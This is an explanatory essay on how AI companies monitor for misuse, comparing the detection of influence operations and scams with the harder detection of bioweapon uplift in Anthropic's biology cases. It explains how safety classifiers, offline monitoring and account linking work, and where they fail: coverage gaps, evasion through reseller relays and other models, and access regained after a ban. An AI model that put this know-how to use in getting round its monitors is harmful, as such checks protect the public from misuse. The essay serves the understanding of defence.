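# Why detecting influence operations does not transfer easily to detecting bioweapon uplift

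## What is being detected in each case, and how does an AI company look for it?

AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their services for misuse. In recent years they have found and closed many accounts that used AI models to write covert propaganda or run scams. They also look for people who might use the same models to develop biological weapons, which is rarer but could do far more harm. It is still unclear how much their experience with propaganda and fraud helps them find weapons work.

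Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which the company's threat intelligence team describes misuse of its model Claude in seven areas, including nine influence operations and five biology cases. The report is the company's own account and has not been independently checked. In one influence operation, a network of about 70 fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles, some of them almost identical and posted within three minutes of each other, which gave investigators thousands of items to compare. In one biology case, a scientist used Claude for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The application was a single document of a kind that laboratories produce all the time, and Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant any harm.

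### Deception on one side, dual use on the other

An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic gives the example of an actor who creates a hundred social media accounts, presents them as ordinary citizens of one country and has them all push the same political view for a week. Investigators can prove the deception by showing that one actor runs all hundred accounts. They don't have to prove that the view is false or that any reader believed it. A coordination signal is matching text, timing or infrastructure that indicates that seemingly separate accounts are acting together.

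A scam is deception for money. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) lists cases from OpenAI in which people used ChatGPT while posing as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. The false identity is again a large part of the offence, and victims can confirm it.

Bioweapon uplift, unlike an influence operation, is defined by comparing what a person can do with an AI model to what they could do without it. The definition doesn't include concealment or coordination. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) sets its "High" threshold at a model that could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create a biological threat. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers novices who seek known weapons and, separately, better-resourced teams, some with expert members, who seek new ones. Anthropic expects a novice's project to take months,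 with dozens of questions to the model spread over weeks or longer. A record of such use might look much like a persistent student's.

The resemblance comes from dual use, which means that the same knowledge or work can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, the same information can help someone make a weapon or a vaccine. A model may therefore give a scientist a great deal of uplift in a dangerous subject without any harm resulting.

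### From a flagged request to a ban

The first barrier is the model itself, which companies train to decline dangerous requests. For dual-use questions, OpenAI trains its models to give the general public high-level explanations without the detail a novice would need.

A safety classifier is a smaller automated system that runs alongside the model, checks requests or answers, and flags or blocks those in a restricted area. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, describes OpenAI's monitoring as a filter that picks out biology-related conversations, followed by an analysis of whether the answers are dangerous. If an answer looks unsafe, OpenAI's system blocks it and starts an automated review, with human reviewers where needed. A classifier protects only the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats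 with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifier coverage in August 2026.

Offline monitoring is the analysis of stored conversations. Since no user is waiting for a reply, a company can use slower and more powerful classifiers than it does in real time. Anthropic included this measure in its safeguards plan of May 2025, mainly to find jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. By February 2026 it had cut back on offline monitoring, saying the results had not been "actionable enough to prioritize". That judgment was about the search for jailbreaks. Later in the year, Anthropic searched stored conversations in a different way, starting with who the users were and then looking at what they had asked. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly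 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

To know who its users are, an AI company needs account linking, which ties accounts to one operator through shared payment, network, device or behaviour data. One account may also carry requests from many unrelated people if it belongs to a reseller relay, a service that passes its customers' requests to an AI model through accounts it controls. The grant application reached Claude through such a relay, which had more than a dozen unrelated customers. An intermediary that is a legitimate business can help the AI company tell its users apart. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes "safety identifiers" for the individual users of products built on its models, and OpenAI may block an identifier linked to suspicious biological or chemical activity.

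OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, explains that trained reviewers then assess a flagged message together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can pick up a signal without capturing the intent. Some risks become visible only across several conversations. Anthropic's investigators of influence operations also use public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms. The order of these steps can vary, since a tip from an outside investigative project led Anthropic to one of the nine influence operations.

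If the reviewers conclude that a user broke the rules, the company closes the account. OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Anthropic then shares findings with other AI companies and with authorities where it considers this appropriate. OpenAI reports users to the police only in egregious biology cases and, for violence, when there is an imminent and credible risk to other people.

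Most of these steps count as detection and intervention in the taxonomy of biological safeguards drawn up by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Training a model to decline requests belongs to behavioural alignment, and sharing findings with authorities and other organisations belongs to the supporting ecosystem measures. The taxonomy sorts safeguards into five functions:

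| Function | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model | Removing certain texts from the training data |
| Behavioural alignment | Shapes how the model responds | Training it to refuse |
| Detection and intervention | Finds harmful use and acts on it | Safety classifiers, abuse monitoring |
| Access control | Decides who may use which capabilities | Identity checks |
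| Supporting ecosystem measures | Helps others to defend themselves | Support for firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA |

It also distinguishes safeguards inside the model, safeguards in the system around it, and measures in society at large. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that monitoring filters can block legitimate scientific questions and miss a harmful purpose spread over many requests, and that it is hard to define a pattern of abuse without intruding on privacy or flagging harmless research. Access control depends less on detection. Trusted access gives restricted capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked, so legitimacy is assessed before the conversation begins.

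### Blocking, identifying and measuring

"Detection" can refer to three tasks that a company can succeed or fail at separately: blocking an answer, identifying a harmful user, and establishing that the model's help made a difference. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, that some received step-by-step guides, and that OpenAI suspended the accounts. Blocking had therefore failed in some cases. The suspensions don't establish which users were dangerous and which were curious or testing the limits, or whether a guide simple enough for a high-school student added anything to what a search engine would have turned up.

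Researchers can measure uplift in trials, though not in real users. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Anthropic's later *Risk Report* gives an average score of 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4, the company's strongest model at the time of the trial, and 25% for the internet-only group, an uplift of about 2.5 times. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures.

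Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight participants did basic laboratory tasks. It found no uplift, although both groups did surprisingly well, and eight people are too few to settle much either way. Even a large trial would only give an average over volunteers. When a company investigates a real account, it can't observe the same user working without the model, so it has to estimate from the transcript how much the model helped.

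Influence operations have a rough counterpart to this last task. Anthropic rates each one on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far content spread across platforms and audiences. The scale measures an operation's reach, not how much of that reach was due to Claude, so uplift has to be estimated here too. The estimate matters less for influence operations because the deception is reason enough to close the account.

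### Counting hits and false alarms

Four quantities describe how well a detector works. Suppose that a company has 1,000 accounts, that 100 of them truly serve a harmful purpose, and that a detector sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all accounts that are harmful (here 100 of 1,000, or 10%). Recall is the share of harmful accounts that the detector flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that it flags (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are harmful (80 of 125, or 64%). The same measures can be applied to single requests.

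The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. In the example, more than a third of the flagged accounts are harmless, even though the false-positive rate is only 5%. Precision also depends on the base rate, so the same detector is less precise where harmful accounts are rarer.

Filling in such a table requires knowing the truth about each account, including the 20 that the detector missed. In practice, companies rely on confirmed cases, where evidence from outside the detector has established a harmful purpose. A fake newsroom traced to an advertising agency can serve as a confirmed case. It is much less clear what would confirm a harmful purpose behind a grant application.

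### The limits of the company's view

An AI company holds the requests, the answers and the account data, so it can often see an influence operation early. A social media firm usually finds an operation after its content is already circulating, whereas Anthropic may find it while the operators are still choosing targets and writing material. Some requests are suspicious on their own. For example, operators described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms.

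An AI company cannot use its own records to follow content after it leaves the service. Investigators can still find propaganda on websites and social media, because it has to appear in public to have any effect. Laboratory work can stay private, so the company does not see whether the user has the materials, whether an experiment worked, or what an institution intends to do with the result. At best, it can infer some of this from what users upload. In one biology case, the labels on a researcher's data suggested to Anthropic that the group had physical samples of the virus.

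Fraud can also be hard for an AI company to see. Anthropic describes a network of dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any single conversation. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store conversations, so there may be little to examine afterwards. Still, Anthropic argues that AI companies now see threats in real use that governments do not, because researchers disclose things to a model that they would never publish.

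### One craft or two?

The argument against easy transfer is that detecting influence operations has worked because of features that biology work often lacks. A scientist working alone shows no signs of coordination, the outcome is not publicly visible, and the same request may serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme.

The strongest opposing view is that detecting abuse takes the same methods whatever the harm. The way AI companies organise their work supports this. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists one set of tools for all violations, including classifiers, blocklists, user reports, human review and appeals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes refusals, classifiers, offline detection and threat disruption as layers of defence against cyber abuse, an arrangement much like the one for biology. At Anthropic, one team reports on all seven areas. The stronger evidence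 is that its biology investigators relied on signs any fraud analyst would recognise, such as throwaway email addresses, disguised locations and network connections shared with banned accounts. Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced biology will require account and institutional signals, along with stored data.

Evidence that a user is hiding something proves more in an influence operation, where the hidden identity is part of the offence, than in a bioweapons case. A biologist who hides their location may be concealing weapons work, or may live in a country where Anthropic does not offer its service and want help with ordinary research.

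## What made AI-enabled influence operations and scams detectable?

An influence operation has to make a few people look like many. One post from an unknown account changes few minds, so operators write large numbers of posts and spread them over accounts that seem unrelated. Most scammers also have to contact many people, because few who receive a first message ever pay. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) divides a typical scam into a "ping" (making contact), a "zing" (stirring up a strong emotion such as attraction or fear) and a "sting" (taking the money). Scammers repeat these stages with every target, often using the same script.

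AI models let operators produce large amounts of text with little effort, but operators still have to request it, and they tend to do so in the same way each time. Anthropic describes an operator in Kenya who had Claude write political tweets in batches of exactly 50 and used the same template to advertise retail brands. Investigators therefore can't tell propaganda from marketing by repetition alone. They also need evidence that someone is hiding who is behind the content.

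Pretending to be many people takes accounts, websites and invented names. Operators usually get these in bulk, so the creation dates cluster and the sites often share hosting. Because platforms ban fake accounts, operators must keep replacing them, and each new account is another chance to make a mistake that links it to the old ones.

Large operations also produce records. In a case OpenAI calls "Date Bait", scammers who were very likely in Cambodia posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men. They used ChatGPT to write daily reports on their victims, including an estimated "kill" value for each victim's final payment. A few gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. Such records show intent much more directly than traffic patterns do, but their figures may be wrong. The scammers seemed to be taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

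### Detecting coordination with an algorithm

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method for finding accounts that act together. They assume that genuine users behave more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. The method doesn't need any examples of known propaganda accounts to learn from. It has four steps:

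1. **Choose a trace.** The investigator guesses what coordinated accounts would have in common, such as images, links, hashtags or posting times, and sets aside accounts with too little activity to compare.
2. **Connect accounts to traces.** The algorithm links each account to everything of that kind it has posted. Popular items can get less weight, since it isn't suspicious for many accounts to mention the same celebrity.
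3. **Compare the accounts.** The algorithm drops the traces and links the accounts directly to each other. The more two accounts have in common, the stronger the link.
4. **Keep the improbable matches.** The investigator discards the weak links. Accounts that remain connected, directly or through other accounts, form a cluster.

The Jaccard coefficient is a simple measure of how similar two accounts' posts are. It is the number of items both accounts have posted divided by the number of distinct items they have posted between them. Suppose accounts A and B have each posted five images, four of which are the same. They have posted six distinct images between them, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. Account C has also posted five images but has only one in common with A. A and C have posted nine distinct images between them, so their similarity is 1/9, or 0.11.

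The Jaccard coefficient treats a viral post and an obscure one alike. For retweets, Pacheco and colleagues used TF-IDF weighting, which counts rare items more heavily. In its usual form, it multiplies how often an account shared an item by log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a post retweeted by 5,000 gets a weight of about 0.7, and one retweeted by five gets about 7.6. The cosine similarity of two accounts' lists of weights is 1 if they retweeted the same posts in the same proportions, and 0 if they retweeted none of the same posts.

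The researchers tried the method on five sets of Twitter data:

| Trace | Setting | What counted as a match | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account names | Accounts that users had submitted to a bot-checking service | Using the same name at different times | A network of 7,879 accounts |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | Posting many of the same images | 315 accounts in three groups, on both sides of the protests |
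| Hashtags | US midterm elections of 2018 | Posting the same sequence of at least five hashtags in a day | 1,809 accounts |
| Retweets | Disinformation about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group | Retweeting many of the same posts | Groups for and against the White Helmets |
| Timing | Cryptocurrency promotion | Posting in the same 30-minute windows | Groups pushing particular coins, along with spam and advertising |

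Accounts can coordinate without bad intent. The largest hashtag group on one day was 404 accounts that had used an app to send tweets in favour of stricter gun laws. Members of a social movement may agree to use the same hashtags, and the share button on a news site can produce thousands of identical messages. Pacheco and colleagues therefore recommend that a person inspect each suspicious cluster.

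The choice of threshold also matters. In three of the five studies, the researchers kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of links. Such a cut-off always leaves some links, even in data where nobody is coordinating. The researchers suggest that future work use a stricter test, shuffling the data at random many times and checking how often an equally strong link appears by chance. In three studies they estimated precision by examining accounts by hand, but this does not measure recall.

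Other researchers have applied the same idea to other traces. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) describes tools that look for identical text, similar text, or replies to the same post. One method counts a shared link only if both accounts posted it within a short time of each other.

Pacheco and colleagues expected operators to start paraphrasing their messages with language models, which would make text matching less useful. They looked at hashtags partly because a paraphrased message would probably keep them. Paraphrasing is a problem mainly for social media companies. If an operator asks a model for 50 versions of a message, the AI company has the request in its records.

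### Four operations on Claude

The fake news network of about 70 sites left almost all of these traces. Anthropic attributes it to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The agency registered the domains within ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted all the sites in one place. It published in about 20 languages under the names of journalists who didn't exist. Each site had a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts, most created in June and July 2025, commented on the content.

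On Claude, however, all of this came from a single account, so a search for Claude accounts acting together would have found nothing. The repetition was within the account, where every request specified the same output format, exact character limits, and three or four internal links per article. Anthropic noticed signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published their near-identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, with the tone varied for each site's regional audience. Anthropic credits the discovery to investigations already under way into influence operations in the region, but doesn't say whether the simultaneous articles started the case or confirmed an existing suspicion. The shared hosting then tied the sites to one operator.

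Anthropic's "internal detections" picked up an account building an election manipulation platform for use in Malaysia. Anthropic links the platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology firm that sold access to it. The platform controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts, ran a fake news site and profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. The operator presented it as a tool against disinformation, but Claude's work on it made this hard to believe. One dashboard had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic then used technical details from the account to map the rest of the operation.

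A person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. A program called "fake_news_3.py" requested 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, the equivalent of 100 batches. The operator also wrote that "no one knows the news is fake", which left little doubt about the intent. Anthropic found the operation through internal investigations, which it doesn't describe further. It expects the operator to try again and has built detections based on the operation's behavior, some of which, like the batch format, wouldn't change with a new account.

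Anthropic doesn't report what first exposed a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a studio based in China. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, although about three quarters of the profiles were AI personas. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio also paid real people to make video calls so that users would believe the other profiles were genuine.

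A legitimate companion app also sends many messages from invented characters, so the number of messages wasn't suspicious in itself, and the studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of such an app. However, the studio reached Claude through resellers and throwaway accounts, and Anthropic notes that its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. If that is what happened here, Anthropic detected the studio by how it obtained access, and found out only afterwards that it was deceiving its users.

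Even in influence operations, the accounts may show no sign of coordination. Anthropic found a group of operators aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement who shared no account infrastructure. Anthropic linked them through a shared AI agent platform on which every workspace followed the same playbook. At least four of them worked for the movement's official media.

Anthropic found seven of its nine influence cases through its own detections or investigations, and the other two through outside tips. It rarely explains what triggered an internal finding, so its report is better evidence of how investigators confirm an operation than of what prompts them to look.

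### Matching public posts to generated text

An AI company can search the internet for text that its own model wrote. In a case called "Fish Food", OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network. One user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, posted by six different accounts. None of the accounts that posted the user's comments had a declared connection to Rybar.

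A social media company would have seen only six accounts making separate comments, whereas OpenAI could see that all six comments had the same origin. Six unrelated people would be very unlikely to each post a text from the same batch. OpenAI still couldn't establish how the tweets got from ChatGPT to the accounts, which also seem to have posted material from elsewhere.

Minor edits to a model's output don't necessarily prevent investigators from matching it to published text. In "Trolling Stone", an operation about the arrest of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina, OpenAI found an article online that was almost identical to ChatGPT's version. Someone had removed the em dashes, probably to make it look less like AI writing.

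Matched posts can also lead to a larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts. The users prompted ChatGPT in Russian and told it to hide any linguistic clues to their origin. OpenAI found the resulting posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, many of which promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The articles on the institute's website didn't come from ChatGPT. OpenAI checked a sample of 36 and found that the institute had copied 34 from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name.

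When there is no text to match, investigators can compare how accounts behave. In June 2026, OpenAI described X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT user data had been compromised. None of these posts seemed to come from ChatGPT, but the accounts repeatedly reposted and interacted with accounts from an influence operation that likely originated in China. Accounts from both groups also quoted the same unrelated tweet within a few hours, and all the accounts that quoted it dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI concluded that the accounts were probably part of one operation. It used much the same reasoning as Pacheco and colleagues' algorithm, but by hand and on a small scale.

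Text matching is less useful when people write the content themselves, because a search for ChatGPT's writing would miss it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, covers a Russian operation that ran the Social Research Center, a fake research organisation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the organisation's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently didn't know who they were working for.

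The center's name appeared in internal reports that the operators wrote with ChatGPT, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. But the operators also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they had no part in but could take credit for. An operation's internal reports may therefore reliably show who is working together but not what they achieved.

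Scammers do much of their work in private messages, which an AI company can't search, but they still have to advertise. In "False Witness", a scam that offered to recover money for earlier fraud victims, OpenAI found the websites of fake law firms, some of which used the same invented lawyers. There was no sign that the firms had licences, and some of their street addresses didn't seem to exist. The FBI and at least one law firm that the scammers had impersonated also issued public warnings, so investigators could confirm the fraud without relying on ChatGPT records.

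### How far the content spread

Nimmo (2020) proposed the Breakout Scale because the effect of an influence operation on people's opinions is hard to measure. Outsiders usually don't know what the operators wanted, and many other things influence opinion at the same time. In 2016, for example, Russian operators secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston. Fewer than a dozen people came to one and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Outsiders can't tell whether the operators succeeded without knowing their aim.

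The scale instead measures how far content travels. Nimmo starts with the community where the operators first plant a message and looks for "breakout", which happens when other people carry it into new communities. The first five examples below use Anthropic's and OpenAI's ratings. The last is Nimmo's example of a leak that had political consequences.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
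| One | One platform, no breakout | Kenyan tweets |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several without | French agency's network, Malaysian platform |
| Three | Breakout on several platforms | "Fish Food" |
| Four | Mainstream media carry the content | "Trolling Stone" |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | Social Research Center |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russian leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016 |

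According to CNA, the Social Research Center was the first Category Five operation that OpenAI had disrupted since it began publishing these reports. Most of the other operations reached few real people. In the "Fish Food" batch, a tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers had more than 150,000 views, while another from an account with 827 followers had 57. Since both tweets came from the same prompt, the difference in views probably had more to do with the accounts than with the use of AI.

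Companies don't always apply the scale strictly. Anthropic puts the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but found no evidence that they reached an audience beyond the channels that posted them. By Nimmo's definition, that sounds more like Category Two, unless some of the channels were independent of the operator.

The scale is also a poor fit for operations that don't seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes this criticism and proposes a framework that accounts for individual conversations and ties within a community. In the Iranian opposition case, for example, the operators had Claude impersonate a real activist in private conversations with his contacts. Anthropic placed the operation in Category Two, but a few such conversations could seriously harm the people involved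 even if the content never spread.

A low rating may also just mean that the company closed the accounts before the content had a chance to spread.

### Operations that nobody found

These cases don't provide a detection rate, because they include only the operations that somebody found. If Anthropic caught nine influence operations on Claude, its recall was 90% if there were ten in total and 1% if there were 900, and the published evidence would look the same either way. The nine are also only some of the operations that Anthropic has disrupted.

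The known cases probably overrepresent careless operators. Someone who reuses a template thousands of times or names their employer in a prompt is easier to catch than someone who does neither. Operations run by a few people may also leave much less material to compare. Companies use what they learn from each case to improve their detectors, which should make them better at finding similar operations but not necessarily different ones.

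An operation may also continue where an AI company can't see it. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who later became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI might never have learned this if the user hadn't come back. Even then, OpenAI could find only part of the activity online because, according to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's social media accounts within days. Nimmo says investigators very rarely see an operation from the start and typically work with partial data.

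In principle, two companies could estimate how many operations they miss by comparing their findings, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by marking one catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in the next. If one company already knew about most of the operations the other had found on its own, there would probably be few left to find. But the method requires independent searches, and AI companies share leads. For example, Anthropic found the Kenyan operation because of a tip from OpenAI.

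## What has suspected biological weapons work looked like on an AI service?

The users in Anthropic's five biology cases were working scientists who wanted Claude's help with grant applications, study plans, data analysis and progress reports. None of them asked for a weapon. Anthropic chose the cases to illustrate work that could support weapons development and the difficult judgments that such work requires.

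Anthropic had less reason to worry about trained scientists when its models were weaker. Its tests clearly showed that models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance for its current models.

The company doesn't name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, and it leaves out much of the biological detail. It says identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. Without the names, outside experts can't look up the laboratories and judge for themselves.

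| Request | What drew attention | Models | Did the classifier block it? | Help that Claude gave | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application for research on enhancing the chikungunya virus | A blocked request and a link to a military institute | Not stated | Yes, but later editing went through | Editing of later research documents | Whether another company's model helped with the application |
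| Planning and analysis for avian influenza research | Not stated; the user hid their location and identity | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Not on these models | Study design, data analysis and editing, which Anthropic considers limited uplift | Whether the planned experiments took place |
| Grant application for orthopoxvirus research | Not stated; the account had links to banned accounts | Opus 5 | No | A complete draft | Whether the project went ahead |
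| Catalogue of venom toxins and software for designing new ones | Not stated; the user evaded regional restrictions | Not stated | Largely not | Work on the catalogue and the software | Whether anyone would use the results to cause harm |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Not stated; the user evaded regional restrictions | Not stated | Largely not | Research help and progress reports | Why the researcher wanted the reports to be vague |

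The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds that none of the biology cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models. The cases therefore don't show how well the stricter biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 work.

### The virus research

In May 2026, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property, on the virus's ability to spread and escape the immune system. Anthropic accepts that similar work could lead to better vaccines and treatments, but it could also make the virus more dangerous. Because chikungunya circulates naturally, a deliberate release would be hard to tell apart from an ordinary outbreak.

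The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate further, even though its classifier had blocked every exchange about the application. The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Many of the scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions.

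The platform also sent another company's model requests that Claude would refuse. The physician Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic doesn't say which model this was or whether it answered. The scientist may therefore have received help even when Claude blocked a request.

Closing the accounts didn't stop the chikungunya research either. The platform's operator regained access within days, and Claude later helped edit documents from the project. From this, Anthropic inferred that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. NBC News, as quoted by the news site Common Dreams, reported that Anthropic had blocked all of the researchers' attempts, which is true of the grant application but not of the later editing.

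In the avian influenza case, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The researcher was studying how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals and how they cause severe disease outside the respiratory tract. The viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. Research on their adaptation could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also help someone create a dangerous strain or lead to a laboratory accident.

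Anthropic describes Claude's help in this case as "primarily clerical", a surprising term for help with study ideas and design. It reasons that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 can't do expert-level biology, so their suggestions would have added little to what the researcher already knew. It also says that its classifiers forced the researcher to use these weaker models. But it doesn't describe any blocked request to a stronger model, so readers can't tell whether the researcher tried one first.

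It is also unclear how far the laboratory work had progressed. Anthropic says the research plan was at a very early stage, but also presents the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes. Both could be true if the group already had the viruses, as the labels on its data suggested, and was planning a new project.

The application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox, is the clearest example of a strong model doing a large part of a scientist's work. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plans and contingency plans. The laboratory it described had links to a state and access to high-containment facilities.

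The project aimed to understand how these viruses disable the immune system, and explicitly focused on weakening them. Anthropic notes that the same knowledge would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the viruses' ability to do this. It's hard to say how much uplift Claude provided. The draft must have saved time, but a group with the facilities for such work could probably have written an application without help.

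### The toxin research

A request for help with a toxin is weak evidence of a harmful purpose, because many toxins have medical or research uses. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny amounts of it to treat migraines. The CIA stockpiled saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for suicide and assassination, and scientists use it to study how nerves send signals.

In the venom case, a researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of toxins from several groups of venomous animals, and software to design improved versions of them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. However, some of the toxins act on targets involved in paralysis, so the same software could help design harmful compounds. The Australia Group, an association of countries that coordinates export controls, restricts trade in some of the toxins that such compounds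 derive from.

Anthropic gives two further reasons for concern. The researcher cited articles about the dual-use nature of protein design, which suggests they knew about the risk, but a responsible scientist would probably cite such articles too. International compliance assessments had also raised concerns about the researcher's location, this class of toxins and the use of AI to develop biological weapons. These assessments are more informative because they come from outside the conversations, but they aren't evidence about this particular researcher.

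In the other toxin case, a researcher on a national research programme used Claude to redesign various toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes. The work also covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic fever virus that the World Health Organization lists as a research priority because of its epidemic threat.

This researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to keep the identities of the toxin and the viral protein vague. Of all the scientists, this one came closest to hiding the subject of the research, as opposed to who or where they were. Anthropic doesn't say whom the researcher wanted to hide it from. Possible reasons include keeping a weapons project secret and protecting unpublished results from competitors.

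The classifier let most of the work in both toxin cases through by design, because its purpose is to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

### How Anthropic found the scientists

Only the chikungunya case has a clear starting point, the blocked grant application. Anthropic says it "discovered" the bird flu researcher and "surfaced" the orthopoxvirus account, without explaining how. It describes suspicious features of both accounts and the connections they used, but it may have noticed these only after it started investigating.

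In both toxin cases, Anthropic cites its policy on supported regions as the basis for the bans, so it could close the accounts without deciding whether the research was harmful. A scientist doing the same work in a country where Claude is available wouldn't have broken that policy, and might never have come to the company's attention.

In its 30-day review, Anthropic started with the institutions instead. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. In the dual-use work Anthropic has seen, Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself.

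As Gounder notes, Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 efforts had dual-use potential. If "most" means more than half, at least 18 were ordinary. The remaining 17 or fewer would only be projects that someone could put to harmful use. The review also can't show how common such work is on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts or conversations it searched. The review presumably missed scientists whose institution Anthropic couldn't identify.

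McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all 35 efforts as involving potentially concerning activity. Anthropic may have contributed to this by introducing the review right after mentioning "potentially concerning activity" on its platform. Readers of the story wouldn't learn that most of the research was ordinary.

### Why a weapons programme might look innocent

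Anthropic argues that openly stating a malicious purpose is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor. A capable group knows that AI companies look for dangerous requests, so it has good reason to present its work as medicine or basic science. People who state a malicious purpose mostly don't know about the monitoring or don't care. A company that searched only for stated intent would tend to miss the most capable groups.

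A user who mentions only peaceful aims isn't necessarily hiding something, because honest biologists do the same. Anthropic says such conversations can still provide "clear warning signs of misuse" when investigators consider them together and in context, but its own cases suggest the signs are often less clear. The evidence that the scientists evaded access restrictions is much stronger than the evidence of how they intended to use the research.

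The scientists doing the work may not know its purpose. Anthropic compares its cases to Biopreparat, a Soviet programme to develop and produce biological weapons. Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Ken Alibek, a former first deputy director of the programme who defected to the United States in 1992, described scientists who learned its real purpose only after being promoted into an inner circle.

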